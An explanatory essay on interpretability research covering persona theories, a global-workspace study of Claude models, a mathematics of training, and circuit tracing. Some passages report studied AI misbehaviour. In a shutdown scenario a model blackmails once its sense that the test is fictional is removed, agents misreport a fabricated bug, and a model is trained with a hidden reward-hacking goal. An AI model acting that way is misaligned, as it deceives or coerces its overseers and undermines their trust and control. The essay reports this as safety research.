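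One experiment counts against the strictest version of the operating system view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the words of a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks, one that the model preferred and one that it strongly preferred to avoid. In one case, it gave a probability of 88% to the side of the coin that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The base model usually gave both sides about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that was supposed to be the user's. Post-training also creates a few new features (under 1% in one study). For such reasons, Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates the probabilities of existing characters, as it does in the table of invented numbers.

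Persona theories make testable predictions. For example, developers who want a model to keep its instructions confidential could train it to claim that it doesn't know them, or to reply that it can't disclose them. A persona theory predicts that the first kind of training will make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things than the second. If the model just learns a stock reply, there should be no such difference.

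### The workspace in the brain

The second theory borrows from research on consciousness. In 1988, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly without our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. We can then talk about it, reason with it and use it to decide what to do. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the difference with posture, which the brain adjusts automatically, and a deliberate plan about where to go shopping.

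Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neuronal version of the theory. It predicts that the workspace has a limited capacity and that faint stimuli can cause "ignition", in which activity either spreads across much of the brain or fades away, with little in between.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something like a global workspace in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They searched for representations that a model could put into words, then checked whether these had the other properties of a workspace. Their claim is about which information the model can use and report, and they take no position on whether it has subjective experience.

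### How the lens works

Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model writes now or later. For layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The fraction is a table of numbers, each giving the effect of changing one activation, at layer ℓ and position t, on one activation in the final layer at the same or a later position t′. Gurnee and colleagues average the table over positions and over a thousand texts, then multiply it by the matrix that converts final activations into token scores. This gives, for each token in the vocabulary, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token. The averaging separates a general readiness to use a word from the effect of an activation in one particular text.

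Many of these directions overlap, and typically only about 25 are active above chance at once. The "J-space" is the set of activation patterns made by adding a few of these directions together. It accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in the activations.

Researchers have used the lens, for example, on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the direction for "spider" is active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" direction and how much along the "ant" direction, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

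### What the interventions did

They ran similar tests for each property they expected a workspace to have:

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Swap the item the model has chosen for another of the same kind | The new item was among the five likeliest answers in 88% of trials |
| Deliberate control | Instruct the model to think of something while copying unrelated text | The concept often appeared in the J-space, and almost never without the instruction |
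| Reasoning | Swap an unstated intermediate step | The answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| Broadcast | Make the same swap in questions that use the concept in different ways | 76 of 192 trials succeeded, or 101 with a swap of double strength |

The first result is not very surprising, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words. The result for reasoning is more informative, and a further experiment strengthened it. Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate step without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied that step. They then split the representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically held 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they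 prevented the remainder from affecting the J-space, swapping the remainder changed the answer in 6% of trials.

For these questions, the J-space part of the representation nearly screens off the rest, meaning that once it is fixed, the rest has little further effect on the answer. The evidence for broadcast is weaker, since most of the swaps failed at normal strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

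Routine processing should also not depend on the workspace. When the model read a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer about which language the passage was in, and changed the famous author it named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

An experiment on line breaks gave a similar result. To break lines in the right place, a model has to keep track of their length. In one passage, no numbers appeared in the J-space while the model did this, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect on the line break. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

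Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, across a range of layers. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to near zero, but barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could use the written text for some of what it would otherwise use the J-space for.

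The J-space can also help explain behaviour that matters for safety. In one fictional scenario, an AI assistant that is about to be shut down discovers information it could use for blackmail. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's J-space, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for these words, it did so in 13 of 180. The share of runs in which it said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on signs that the situation was not real.

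### Did the neuroscience add predictions?

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, collects replies from outside researchers whom Anthropic invited to comment on the work. Dehaene and Naccache, both neuroscientists, saw an early draft and pointed out that it did not demonstrate ignition. They suggested several further tests, and the Anthropic team ran versions of some of them.

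To test ignition, the team replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they switched sharply from one country to the other.

Another test used passages that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre. The model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to name France when it was supposed to name a different country. Researchers use the same contrast in experiments on people to separate deliberate control from automatic responses.

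In these cases, the theory led to experiments whose results nobody knew in advance, which the persona theory did not do for emergent misalignment. However, the ignition result has a less interesting possible explanation, because a network could switch sharply between options without broadcasting anything. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Janiak and others, which found that activations in the middle layers tend to stay stable as an input changes and then shift abruptly. Steering between days of the week also changed a model's output in steps.

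Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, distinguish three claims in their commentary. The weakest is that a model has some representations it can report and reason with. A stronger claim is that these form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what effects it has. The strongest is that the stream has all the features of a global workspace, including specialised modules that receive its contents. They find strong evidence for the weakest claim but are not yet convinced of the others.

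Their main alternative explanation is that the lens creates some of the apparent unity. It picks out directions with large effects on later words, so these directions should also have unusually wide effects inside the network, even if each works through a separate mechanism. Butlin and colleagues do not think this makes the findings trivial, since directions that affect later words did not have to affect reasoning as well. The lens also covers only concepts named by a single token, so it may miss part of a real workspace and give a misleading estimate of its capacity.

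The words "automatic" and "flexible" raise a different problem. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space. They also suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a definition of "automatic" for language models, but then the claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space would be true by definition. They propose a more useful rule, that the J-space is necessary when the model has to pass an intermediate result to whichever operation the context requires. Researchers could use this rule to sort new tasks before testing them.

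Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models, and independent evidence is still limited. The commentaries include a replication of some findings on an open-weight model, contributed by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and the Hugging Face article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a global workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible processing, one that brains and artificial systems both converge on. This is the sort of principle that cyberneticists hoped to find. But transformers lack the recurrent loops that sustain activity in the brain's workspace. Claude also learned from human writing, so some of its resemblance to the brain may come from its training data.

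### Where the two theories overlap

The workspace research also bears on personas. When a user mentioned having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, "unsafe" and "dangerous" appeared in the post-trained model's J-space while it was still processing the message. At the same point, the base model's J-space contained "pain", "now" and "feels". Similar differences occurred in several other kinds of prompt. Post-training therefore seems to give the Assistant's reactions a special place in the network, even when someone else is speaking. This is some evidence against the idea that the Assistant is represented like any other character.

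Gurnee and colleagues derived a new training method from their theory. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then training it to say something in one situation should affect how it reasons in similar situations, even when it says nothing of the kind. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, added a question that invited reflection, and trained the model only on replies that applied ethical principles to the task. They then tested it without any such question, on a scale from 0 (openly honest) to 1 (actively deceptive):

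| Test | Before training | After training | After training, with ethics-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a software bug that the agent had fabricated | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Playing a role with a hidden deceptive instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The prediction was correct, but the persona theory also predicts the same improvement. Someone who reflects on ethical principles in the middle of a task is probably honest, so training on such reflections should make the Assistant more honest in general. Marks and colleagues describe a similar effect in a model trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

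The last column of the table supports the workspace theory more than the persona theory, because the persona theory does not specify which representations carry the improvement. In the first test, removing the directions reversed almost all of the improvement and had no effect on the original model. The second test is less clear, because the same kind of removal also raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48. It would be useful to train another model to be equally honest using examples of honest conduct, without reflections, and then remove the same directions. If the improvement disappeared again, the J-space would probably carry the Assistant's honesty however the model had acquired it. If the improvement remained, the result would apply only to honesty learned through reflection.

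## Can a mathematics of training supply a general theory?

The theories of superposition, personas and the workspace mainly describe what trained networks contain. Another approach is to study training itself, which follows the same rules whatever the network learns. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors argue that a mathematical theory of training is starting to emerge. They call it "learning mechanics" by analogy with mechanics in physics, which studies how forces move objects. In training, the weights move, and the gradient, which measures how the error changes with each weight, acts like a force.

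Researchers know a network's design, its data, its objective and the rule that updates its weights, and they can record every quantity during training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues therefore see complexity as the main obstacle, whereas the cyberneticians' difficulty with the brain was lack of access.

### Why an older theory failed

From the mid-1980s, the dominant theory of machine learning tried to guarantee how well a system would do on new examples. Its results had this form:

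error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + penalty for complexity.

The penalty grows with the range of patterns the system could fit. For large networks, the penalty was so big that the guarantee was worthless, but theorists hoped to find a better measure of complexity.

*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a blog post from April 2026, describes the experiment that did most to end this hope. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels. One standard network learned the random labels of 95.2% of its training images. Nobody can predict random labels for new images, so the penalty for this network must be large. But with real labels, the same kind of network does well on new images. A measure that depends only on the network and the training method gives the same penalty in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

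Learning mechanics seeks accurate predictions of average behaviour, which researchers can check by experiment, rather than worst-case guarantees.

### Five lines of evidence

Simon, Kunin and colleagues base their optimism on five kinds of result:

- theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly;
- networks often become easier to describe in extreme limits, such as infinite width;
- some large-scale quantities follow simple empirical laws;
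- theorists can separate the effects of training settings, such as the learning rate, from those of the network's size;
- different networks often end up alike, although the evidence on shared representations is mixed.

The classic solvable case is a network without the non-linear steps between its layers. The smallest version has two weights, a and b, and outputs abx for an input x. Suppose the right answer is sx, and the two weights start out small and equal. If training takes very small steps, the product p = ab follows

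dp/dt = 2p(s − p).

Growth is slow while p is small, then speeds up, and levels off as p approaches s. Suppose a task has two independent parts, with strengths of 3 and 1, and both products start at 0.01. At time 1, the network has learned 57% of the stronger part and 7% of the weaker one. At time 3, it has learned over 99% of the stronger part and 80% of the weaker one.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that larger networks of this kind, with suitable starting weights, also learn the strongest patterns first. Ordinary networks, too, often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. Sudden progress after a long plateau therefore does not necessarily mean that the network has found a clever algorithm.

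Theorists are also solving more realistic cases. In July 2026, Jean Barbier and four colleagues published a calculation of how much data one type of deep network needs, according to Primorski dnevnik's *Prišli do prelomnega odkritja o tem, kako se UI uči*.

The infinite-width limit matters more directly for interpretability. In the "lazy" version of this limit, the network fits the data well through many tiny weight changes that barely alter its internal representations. In the "rich" version, the representations adapt to the data and groups of units specialise.

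How far a network's weights move during training can depend on a single number, the factor that multiplies its output. In one experiment, a network with 200 units learned to imitate a network with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the error still fell. Someone looking for learned features would find the three directions only in the first case.

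The main practical success concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Under the usual scheme, the best learning rate falls as networks get wider, so a value that works well in a small model can be too high for a large one. Maximal update parameterization, or µP, adjusts the learning rate and starting weights with width so that features still change during training in networks of any width. The best setting then stays almost constant across widths, so developers can find it on a small model. In an interview with Imbue, the AI company that funds his research, Jamie Simon compared this to testing a scale model of a bridge. The theory behind µP concerns extremely wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

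### The edge of stability

The best example of a law in learning mechanics concerns how sharply the error curves around the network's current weights. Take a single weight at a distance w from its best value, with the loss L = ½sw², where s is the curvature. The gradient is sw, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the distance to

w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w.

This is the same formula as for a machine that corrects its course by k times its distance from the goal, with k = ηs. The distance shrinks only if ηs is less than 2, which means that the curvature must be below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.02, the limit is 100:

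| Curvature | Multiplier at each step | Distance from the best value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 90 | −0.8 | 1, −0.8, 0.64, −0.51 |
| 100 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| 110 | −1.2 | 1, −1.2, 1.44, −1.73 |

A real network has a different curvature in each direction, and theorists call the largest one its sharpness. Training can succeed even when sharpness reaches the limit of 2/η. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three network designs on small images at several learning rates, using the whole training set for every step. In each case the sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above it. Cohen's team named this the "edge of stability".

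Training doesn't break down there, because a real loss is not exactly quadratic. Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2022 how the swings correct themselves. In a simplified example, the curvature is a second weight, v, so that L = ½vw². The gradient for v is ½w², so each step lowers v by ½ηw². Small swings barely change v. But if v is 102 and the swings have grown to w = 10, v drops to 101 after one step and 99.9 after two, and the swings start to shrink. In a real network, training then tends to increase the sharpness again.

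The law also predicts the effect of changing the learning rate. If an engineer halves it from 0.02 to 0.01, the sharpness should be able to rise to about 200. Cohen and colleagues later modelled the whole path of the weights closely, for several training methods, as a smooth descent with a penalty on curvature.

There are still large gaps. Nobody has explained quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks, and the most complete results are for training that uses all the data at every step. The law's implications for the finished network are also unclear. In *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic researcher in the field doubts the popular idea that low curvature makes networks do better on new examples, and suspects that low curvature is only a proxy for some more basic property.

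### Scaling laws and the quanta hypothesis

Scaling laws are the strongest large-scale regularity found so far. Developers use them to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data.

The laws are much weaker as explanations. Simon, Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that no framework can robustly predict the exponents in realistic settings from the data and the network's design, although there has been some recent progress. The exponents do not seem to be simple fractions. Most proposed explanations attribute them to structure in the data or to superposition, but the network's design and the training algorithm may also matter.

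In Europa Press' *Investigadores de Harvard tratan de desentrañar la caja negra de las IA*, co-author Alexander Atanasov compares this situation to astronomy before Newton. Kepler found laws that described the planets' orbits, and Newton later explained them with gravity. Deep learning may similarly have laws that describe it but no theory that explains those laws.

One candidate explanation is the quanta hypothesis, which Eric Michaud, another of the co-authors, proposed with colleagues in 2023. It holds that a network acquires many separate skills, or "quanta", roughly in order of how often they are useful. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and the network pays the same penalty each time it needs a skill it lacks. After it has learned the first n skills, the remaining loss is proportional to

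1/(n+1)^(1+α) + 1/(n+2)^(1+α) + …,

which is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. With α = 0.5, a network has to learn four times as many skills to halve the remaining loss. The first skill removes 38% of the loss above the minimum, but the hundredth removes only 0.5% of what is left by then. The total can therefore look smooth even if the network learns every skill abruptly.

Like the theory of superposition, the hypothesis would connect the loss with things inside the network. But the derivation obtains a power law in the loss by assuming one in how often the network needs each skill. A stronger test would be to identify individual skills, measure these frequencies, and calculate the exponent before fitting a curve to the loss. According to *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a correct prediction would suggest that the theory has the right concepts, because the exponent depends on the data, the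 design and the training algorithm together.

### Stages of training

Researchers in developmental interpretability try to link stages of training to changes in a network's internal structure. Their mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same outputs.

The central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. It describes how quickly the volume of weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε decreases. Roughly, this volume is proportional to ε^λ.

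For a single weight w with loss w², the values of w with a loss below 0.0001 span an interval of length 0.02. For the flatter loss w⁴, the interval has length 0.2. The learning coefficient λ is 1/2 for the first loss and 1/4 for the second. A lower λ means that the weights need less precision, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

A Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible settings by how well they explain the data, approximately prefers the region of weights with the lowest value of

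nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of examples and L is the average loss in that region. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Examples | Simple solution (L = 0.50, λ = 10) | Complex solution (L = 0.45, λ = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 795 |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 4,961 |

The preference changes abruptly at about 7,100 examples. The odds favour the simple solution by about 80 to 1 a hundred examples before that point, and the complex one by about as much a hundred examples after it.

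Researchers in this field hope to understand training as a sequence of such transitions. The sudden appearance of induction heads is an obvious candidate. However, the formula describes a Bayesian learner with a growing amount of data, whereas a real network follows one path through the space of weights. To show that a stage of training is such a transition, researchers would need to estimate λ during training and find that it changes when the mechanism forms. Even then, they would still have to look inside the network to identify the mechanism, because λ would not show whether it was an induction head or something else.

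The blog post *The paper that killed deep learning theory* credits singular learning theory with recognising that older theories used the wrong notion of generalisation and ignored the many equivalent settings of the weights. A commenter replied that these insights are much older and mostly unrelated to singular learning theory.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon, Kunin and colleagues do not expect learning mechanics to replace interpretability. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology.

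Learning mechanics could help interpretability by testing its common assumptions. Superposition rests on two of these, that features are directions and that they are sparse. Others include the ideas that features and circuits occupy identifiable parts of the network and that complex computations consist of simpler modules. A theory of training might show when each assumption holds. It might also explain why a mechanism forms, as evolution explains why an organ exists.

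Interpretability researchers, in return, find phenomena for theorists to explain. Their discovery of induction heads and of the circles that networks use for modular addition has already led to mathematical work on why training produces these structures. This exchange is more convincing than the analogy alone because it gives theorists precise targets, which earlier theories, with their very simple models of data, lacked.

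Simon, Kunin and colleagues concede that learning mechanics will be "too low-level" to answer important questions about meaning by itself. They point out how hard it is to write down a function that tells dogs from cats from their pixel values. The edge of stability, for example, is the same whether a network is learning to recognise dogs or cats, so it could not show which features the network uses for either. It also could not show whether a chat assistant's honesty depends on signs that it is being tested.

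The boundary may be less sharp than the analogy suggests. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) proposes treating scientific laws as mechanisms with exceptionally broad scope. On that view, a mechanism that recurred in almost every trained network would be a law. Physics and biology would then study the same kind of thing but differ in how widely their findings apply.

A theory of training also would not remove the need for better reasoning within interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* proposes five principles for turning local findings into cumulative knowledge. They concern what researchers may infer from an experiment on a network, which would remain a problem even if researchers knew exactly how training works.

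### How general is learning mechanics?

The proposal includes seven requirements for the theory, three of which concern its generality. The theory should start from first principles, without unexplained assumptions about the weights. It should describe training, internal representations and final weights in a single account, while leaving out unnecessary detail. It should also include a clear statement of where it stops working.

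Simon, Kunin and colleagues expect a mathematics of training to break down in many small, handcrafted or special cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple picture of realistic networks. That choice is reasonable, but it complicates the partnership with interpretability, because interpretability researchers have found many of their clearest mechanisms in small networks built for one task.

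The first detailed responses were mixed. *Quick Paper Review*, by the same blogger, finds the case for some theory of training stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. It says that most of the research has derived facts people already knew, and that engineers who work on language models have not found academic theories of this kind useful. It accepts µP as the notable exception, but adds that developers could have reached the same methods by experiment or with toy models. Jamie Simon told Imbue that µP was used a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both could be right, since µP can be valuable even if discovering it did not require the full theory.

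*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a similar concern about explanations of deep learning in general. Several plausible explanations may fit the same behaviour, and researchers propose many of them only after seeing the result. Predicting unknown scaling exponents would answer this criticism much better than deriving another known curve.

The review's more serious objection is that learning mechanics gives up on understanding the algorithms that a particular network has learned. This seems correct by the four conditions for a mid-level theory. The edge of stability falls short in the same way as scaling laws. It predicts what happens when an engineer changes the learning rate, but not when someone removes a component from the finished network. Both kinds of law are general largely because they leave out what the network has learned, a trade between generality and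 content that Boulding described in 1956.

Some newer work may narrow this gap. The blogger soon published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, after rereading research on infinitely wide and deep networks and finding parts of it more interesting than expected. In the comments under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a theorist reported unpublished work in which a rich theory, where features change, reproduced the algorithm that networks learn for modular addition, while the lazy theory did not. If the result holds up, the mathematics of training would predict a specific mechanism that researchers had first found by looking inside a network. So far the result applies only to a Bayesian learner, and modular addition is a much simpler task than modeling language.

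Other critics think that theorists should concentrate on the data. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argues that the important complexity is probably in the data, because sophisticated theories of learning have had so little success with the largest models. For example, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but no theory can establish this from the tasks' loss functions alone. The blogger replies that the learning method must matter too, because a rock cannot generalise from any amount of data.

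Simon, Kunin and colleagues want theories of both data and learning, and they list a theory of natural data among their open problems. For the programming languages, researchers could already look inside a trained model and check whether it uses the same components for Ruby and Python. That would measure the similarity after training, but a theory of data and learning would have to predict it beforehand.

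## Do traced mechanisms add up to an account of the whole model?

A mathematical theory of training leaves out most of what a particular network has learned. In circuit tracing, researchers instead take one response from one model and try to reconstruct the steps that produced it. If they could do this for enough responses, the results might combine into an account of the whole model, though it isn't obvious that they would.

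### Building an attribution graph

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on a method for tracing the steps a model takes to produce a single output token. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to the token and the connections between them.

Sparse autoencoders break up a model's activations but not the calculations between layers, so they are not ideal for this purpose. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead trained a "cross-layer transcoder", an auxiliary network that imitates the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. As with a sparse autoencoder, a penalty keeps most features inactive. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active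 per token on average.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For a smaller, 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, the researchers then:

1. run the original model and fix its attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others;
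2. add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output;
3. calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one;
4. work back from the output and discard the features with little influence on it, which typically removes about nine-tenths of them and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained;
5. name the remaining features from the texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand;
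6. suppress or replace a group of features in the original model, and check whether the output and later features change as the graph implies.

In step 3, a contribution is the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight of its connection to the later one. For example, with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error term contributes −0.2, the total input to "say Austin" is 3.

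The error terms guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way. Only step 6 tests whether they do.

### Planning a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

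The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the rhyming sound activated them. The "rabbit" features then contributed to the last word, and also to the earlier word "like", through features that are active before comparisons. Lindsey and colleagues had expected something like the model writing most of the line before choosing a rhyme at the last word, which is possible for a model that predicts one token at a time.

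The team tested this account by changing features in the original model:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "rabbit" at the line break | The model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit" |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" and add "green" at the line break | "Green" became a likely last word |
| Make the same change at any other position | No effect on the last word |
| Add "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems | The line ended with the added word in 70% of cases |

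The third result is evidence that adding a strong "rabbit" signal does more than make the model more likely to write "rabbit" at some point. If that were its only effect, the timing should matter much less. The rest of the line also changed to suit its new ending. In a poem about moonlight, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

This is a good result by the standards for testing a theory of a network's internals, because the researchers had expected a different mechanism and the one they found predicted the effects of interventions on other poems. How often the model plans is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned its ending, or the transcoder may have lacked the relevant features.

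### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say that even in these they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is subjective and is for one version of the method, applied to a model released in October 2024.

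The failures have several causes:

| Prompt | What the graph contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt" | A connection from the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally" | Why the model looked back at that word |
| A multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended | A connection from the letter beside 1945 to the answer | How the model recognised 1945 as correct |
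| A request for malware in scrambled spelling | Features related to refusal | Their origin, because nearly everything on the scrambled words is an error term |

The first case is especially awkward because it is an ordinary example of an induction head, one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models. The method misses it because the researchers fix the attention patterns in advance, so they can see what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it.

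Small gaps also accumulate along a chain of features. If known features supply 80% of the input at every step, they account for 64% of the influence over two steps and 51% over three. In one example graph, features supplied about 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest started at error terms.

The connections that do appear are only roughly right. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of suppressing the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. In their case studies, they usually tried an intervention at several layers and used the layer where it had the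 largest effect. These checks support the broad outline of a graph better than its details.

Other researchers can now test the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, and Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

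In work published in 2026, researchers also tried to avoid the complexity of these graphs. In the workspace experiments on Claude, they used a simpler tool to swap intermediate steps in many questions. This gives a clearer success rate than selected case studies do, but a less detailed account of each answer. Other researchers train transformers in which most weights are zero. The circuits in these models are easier to read, but the models are less capable.

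### From one prompt to many

Each attribution graph covers a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues write that circuit research ultimately aims to find interpretable units whose connections are valid for every input, and they acknowledge that their graphs do not achieve this.

The transcoder provides one set of connections that stay the same for every prompt. Researchers can calculate a weight between any two features from the direction that the earlier one writes to the residual stream and the direction that the later one reads. But millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection. Many large weights connect features that are never active together, so they don't affect the model's behaviour.

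One remedy is to adjust each weight for how the two features behave on real text:

adjusted weight = V × (average of a₁a₂) ÷ (average of a₂),

where a₁ is the activation of the earlier feature and a₂ that of the later one. If V is 0.5 and the earlier feature has an activation of 4 whenever the later one is active, the adjusted weight is 2. If V is 5 but the two are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero.

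This adjustment made many more of the connections interpretable, but it misses an important kind. When Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises a famous name, features for known names suppress features for being unable to answer. If the suppression is complete, the two sets of features are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero even though the connection affects the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they restricted the analysis to the features involved in adding two-digit numbers. Most of the connections among these features made sense. For example, a feature for sums ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

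Some of these features also work outside arithmetic problems. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would finish, and in academic citations. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model can find the publication year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year from which the journal's numbering counts. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

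A mechanism the researchers had found in simple sums also explained behaviour that nobody would have classified as arithmetic, and predicted the effect of an intervention there. This is the best evidence in the two papers that traced mechanisms can combine into something larger.

A second example concerns a model with a hidden goal. Researchers trained it on fictional documents about the biases of reward models, systems that score a chatbot's responses during training. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Further training rewarded the model for catering to some of these biases, and it began to cater to others as well.

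Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 of the short chats they tested. When they presented the same messages without the chat format, it was active in only one. Suppressing this and related features had a large effect on biases that the model had never been trained to satisfy:

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem itself | 48% | 12% |
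| Advising the user to call 911 after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |

A single group of features therefore explains several strange behaviours, as a mid-level theory should. But it explains less of the model's bias towards chocolate, which training had rewarded directly. When the model recommended chocolate in soup, most of the influence on its answer came from ordinary recipe features, through connections that bypassed the bias features. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so both routes mattered.

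### The case for studying the whole system

The philosophers Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should try to explain how a trained system works as a whole. They contrast this with most research on explainable AI, which develops separate methods for separate situations. One method estimates which input features mattered most for a decision, while another works out what an applicant would have to change to get a different decision. Kästner and Crook accept that these methods are useful, but think that no number of such explanations would reveal how the system is organised.

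Their argument starts from safety. Nobody can test a complex system on every possible input, so predicting its behaviour in new situations requires knowledge of how its parts work together. They recommend the strategies that biologists use for organisms:

- **decomposition**, which divides a capacity into simpler functions;
- **localisation**, which assigns each function to a part of the system;
- **recomposition**, which puts the parts back together to see whether they produce the original capacity.

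One of their examples is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This explains why CLIP relied on the label, and it predicts that other labels will cause similar errors. A method that only highlighted the label as the cause of the error would not explain why CLIP relied on it.

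The example is persuasive evidence for the value of looking inside a model, but weaker evidence for the value of understanding the whole system, because the researchers needed to know about one type of neuron, not CLIP's overall organisation. Kästner and Crook would have stronger support if the researchers had used knowledge of the interactions among many parts to predict a failure that no single part could explain.

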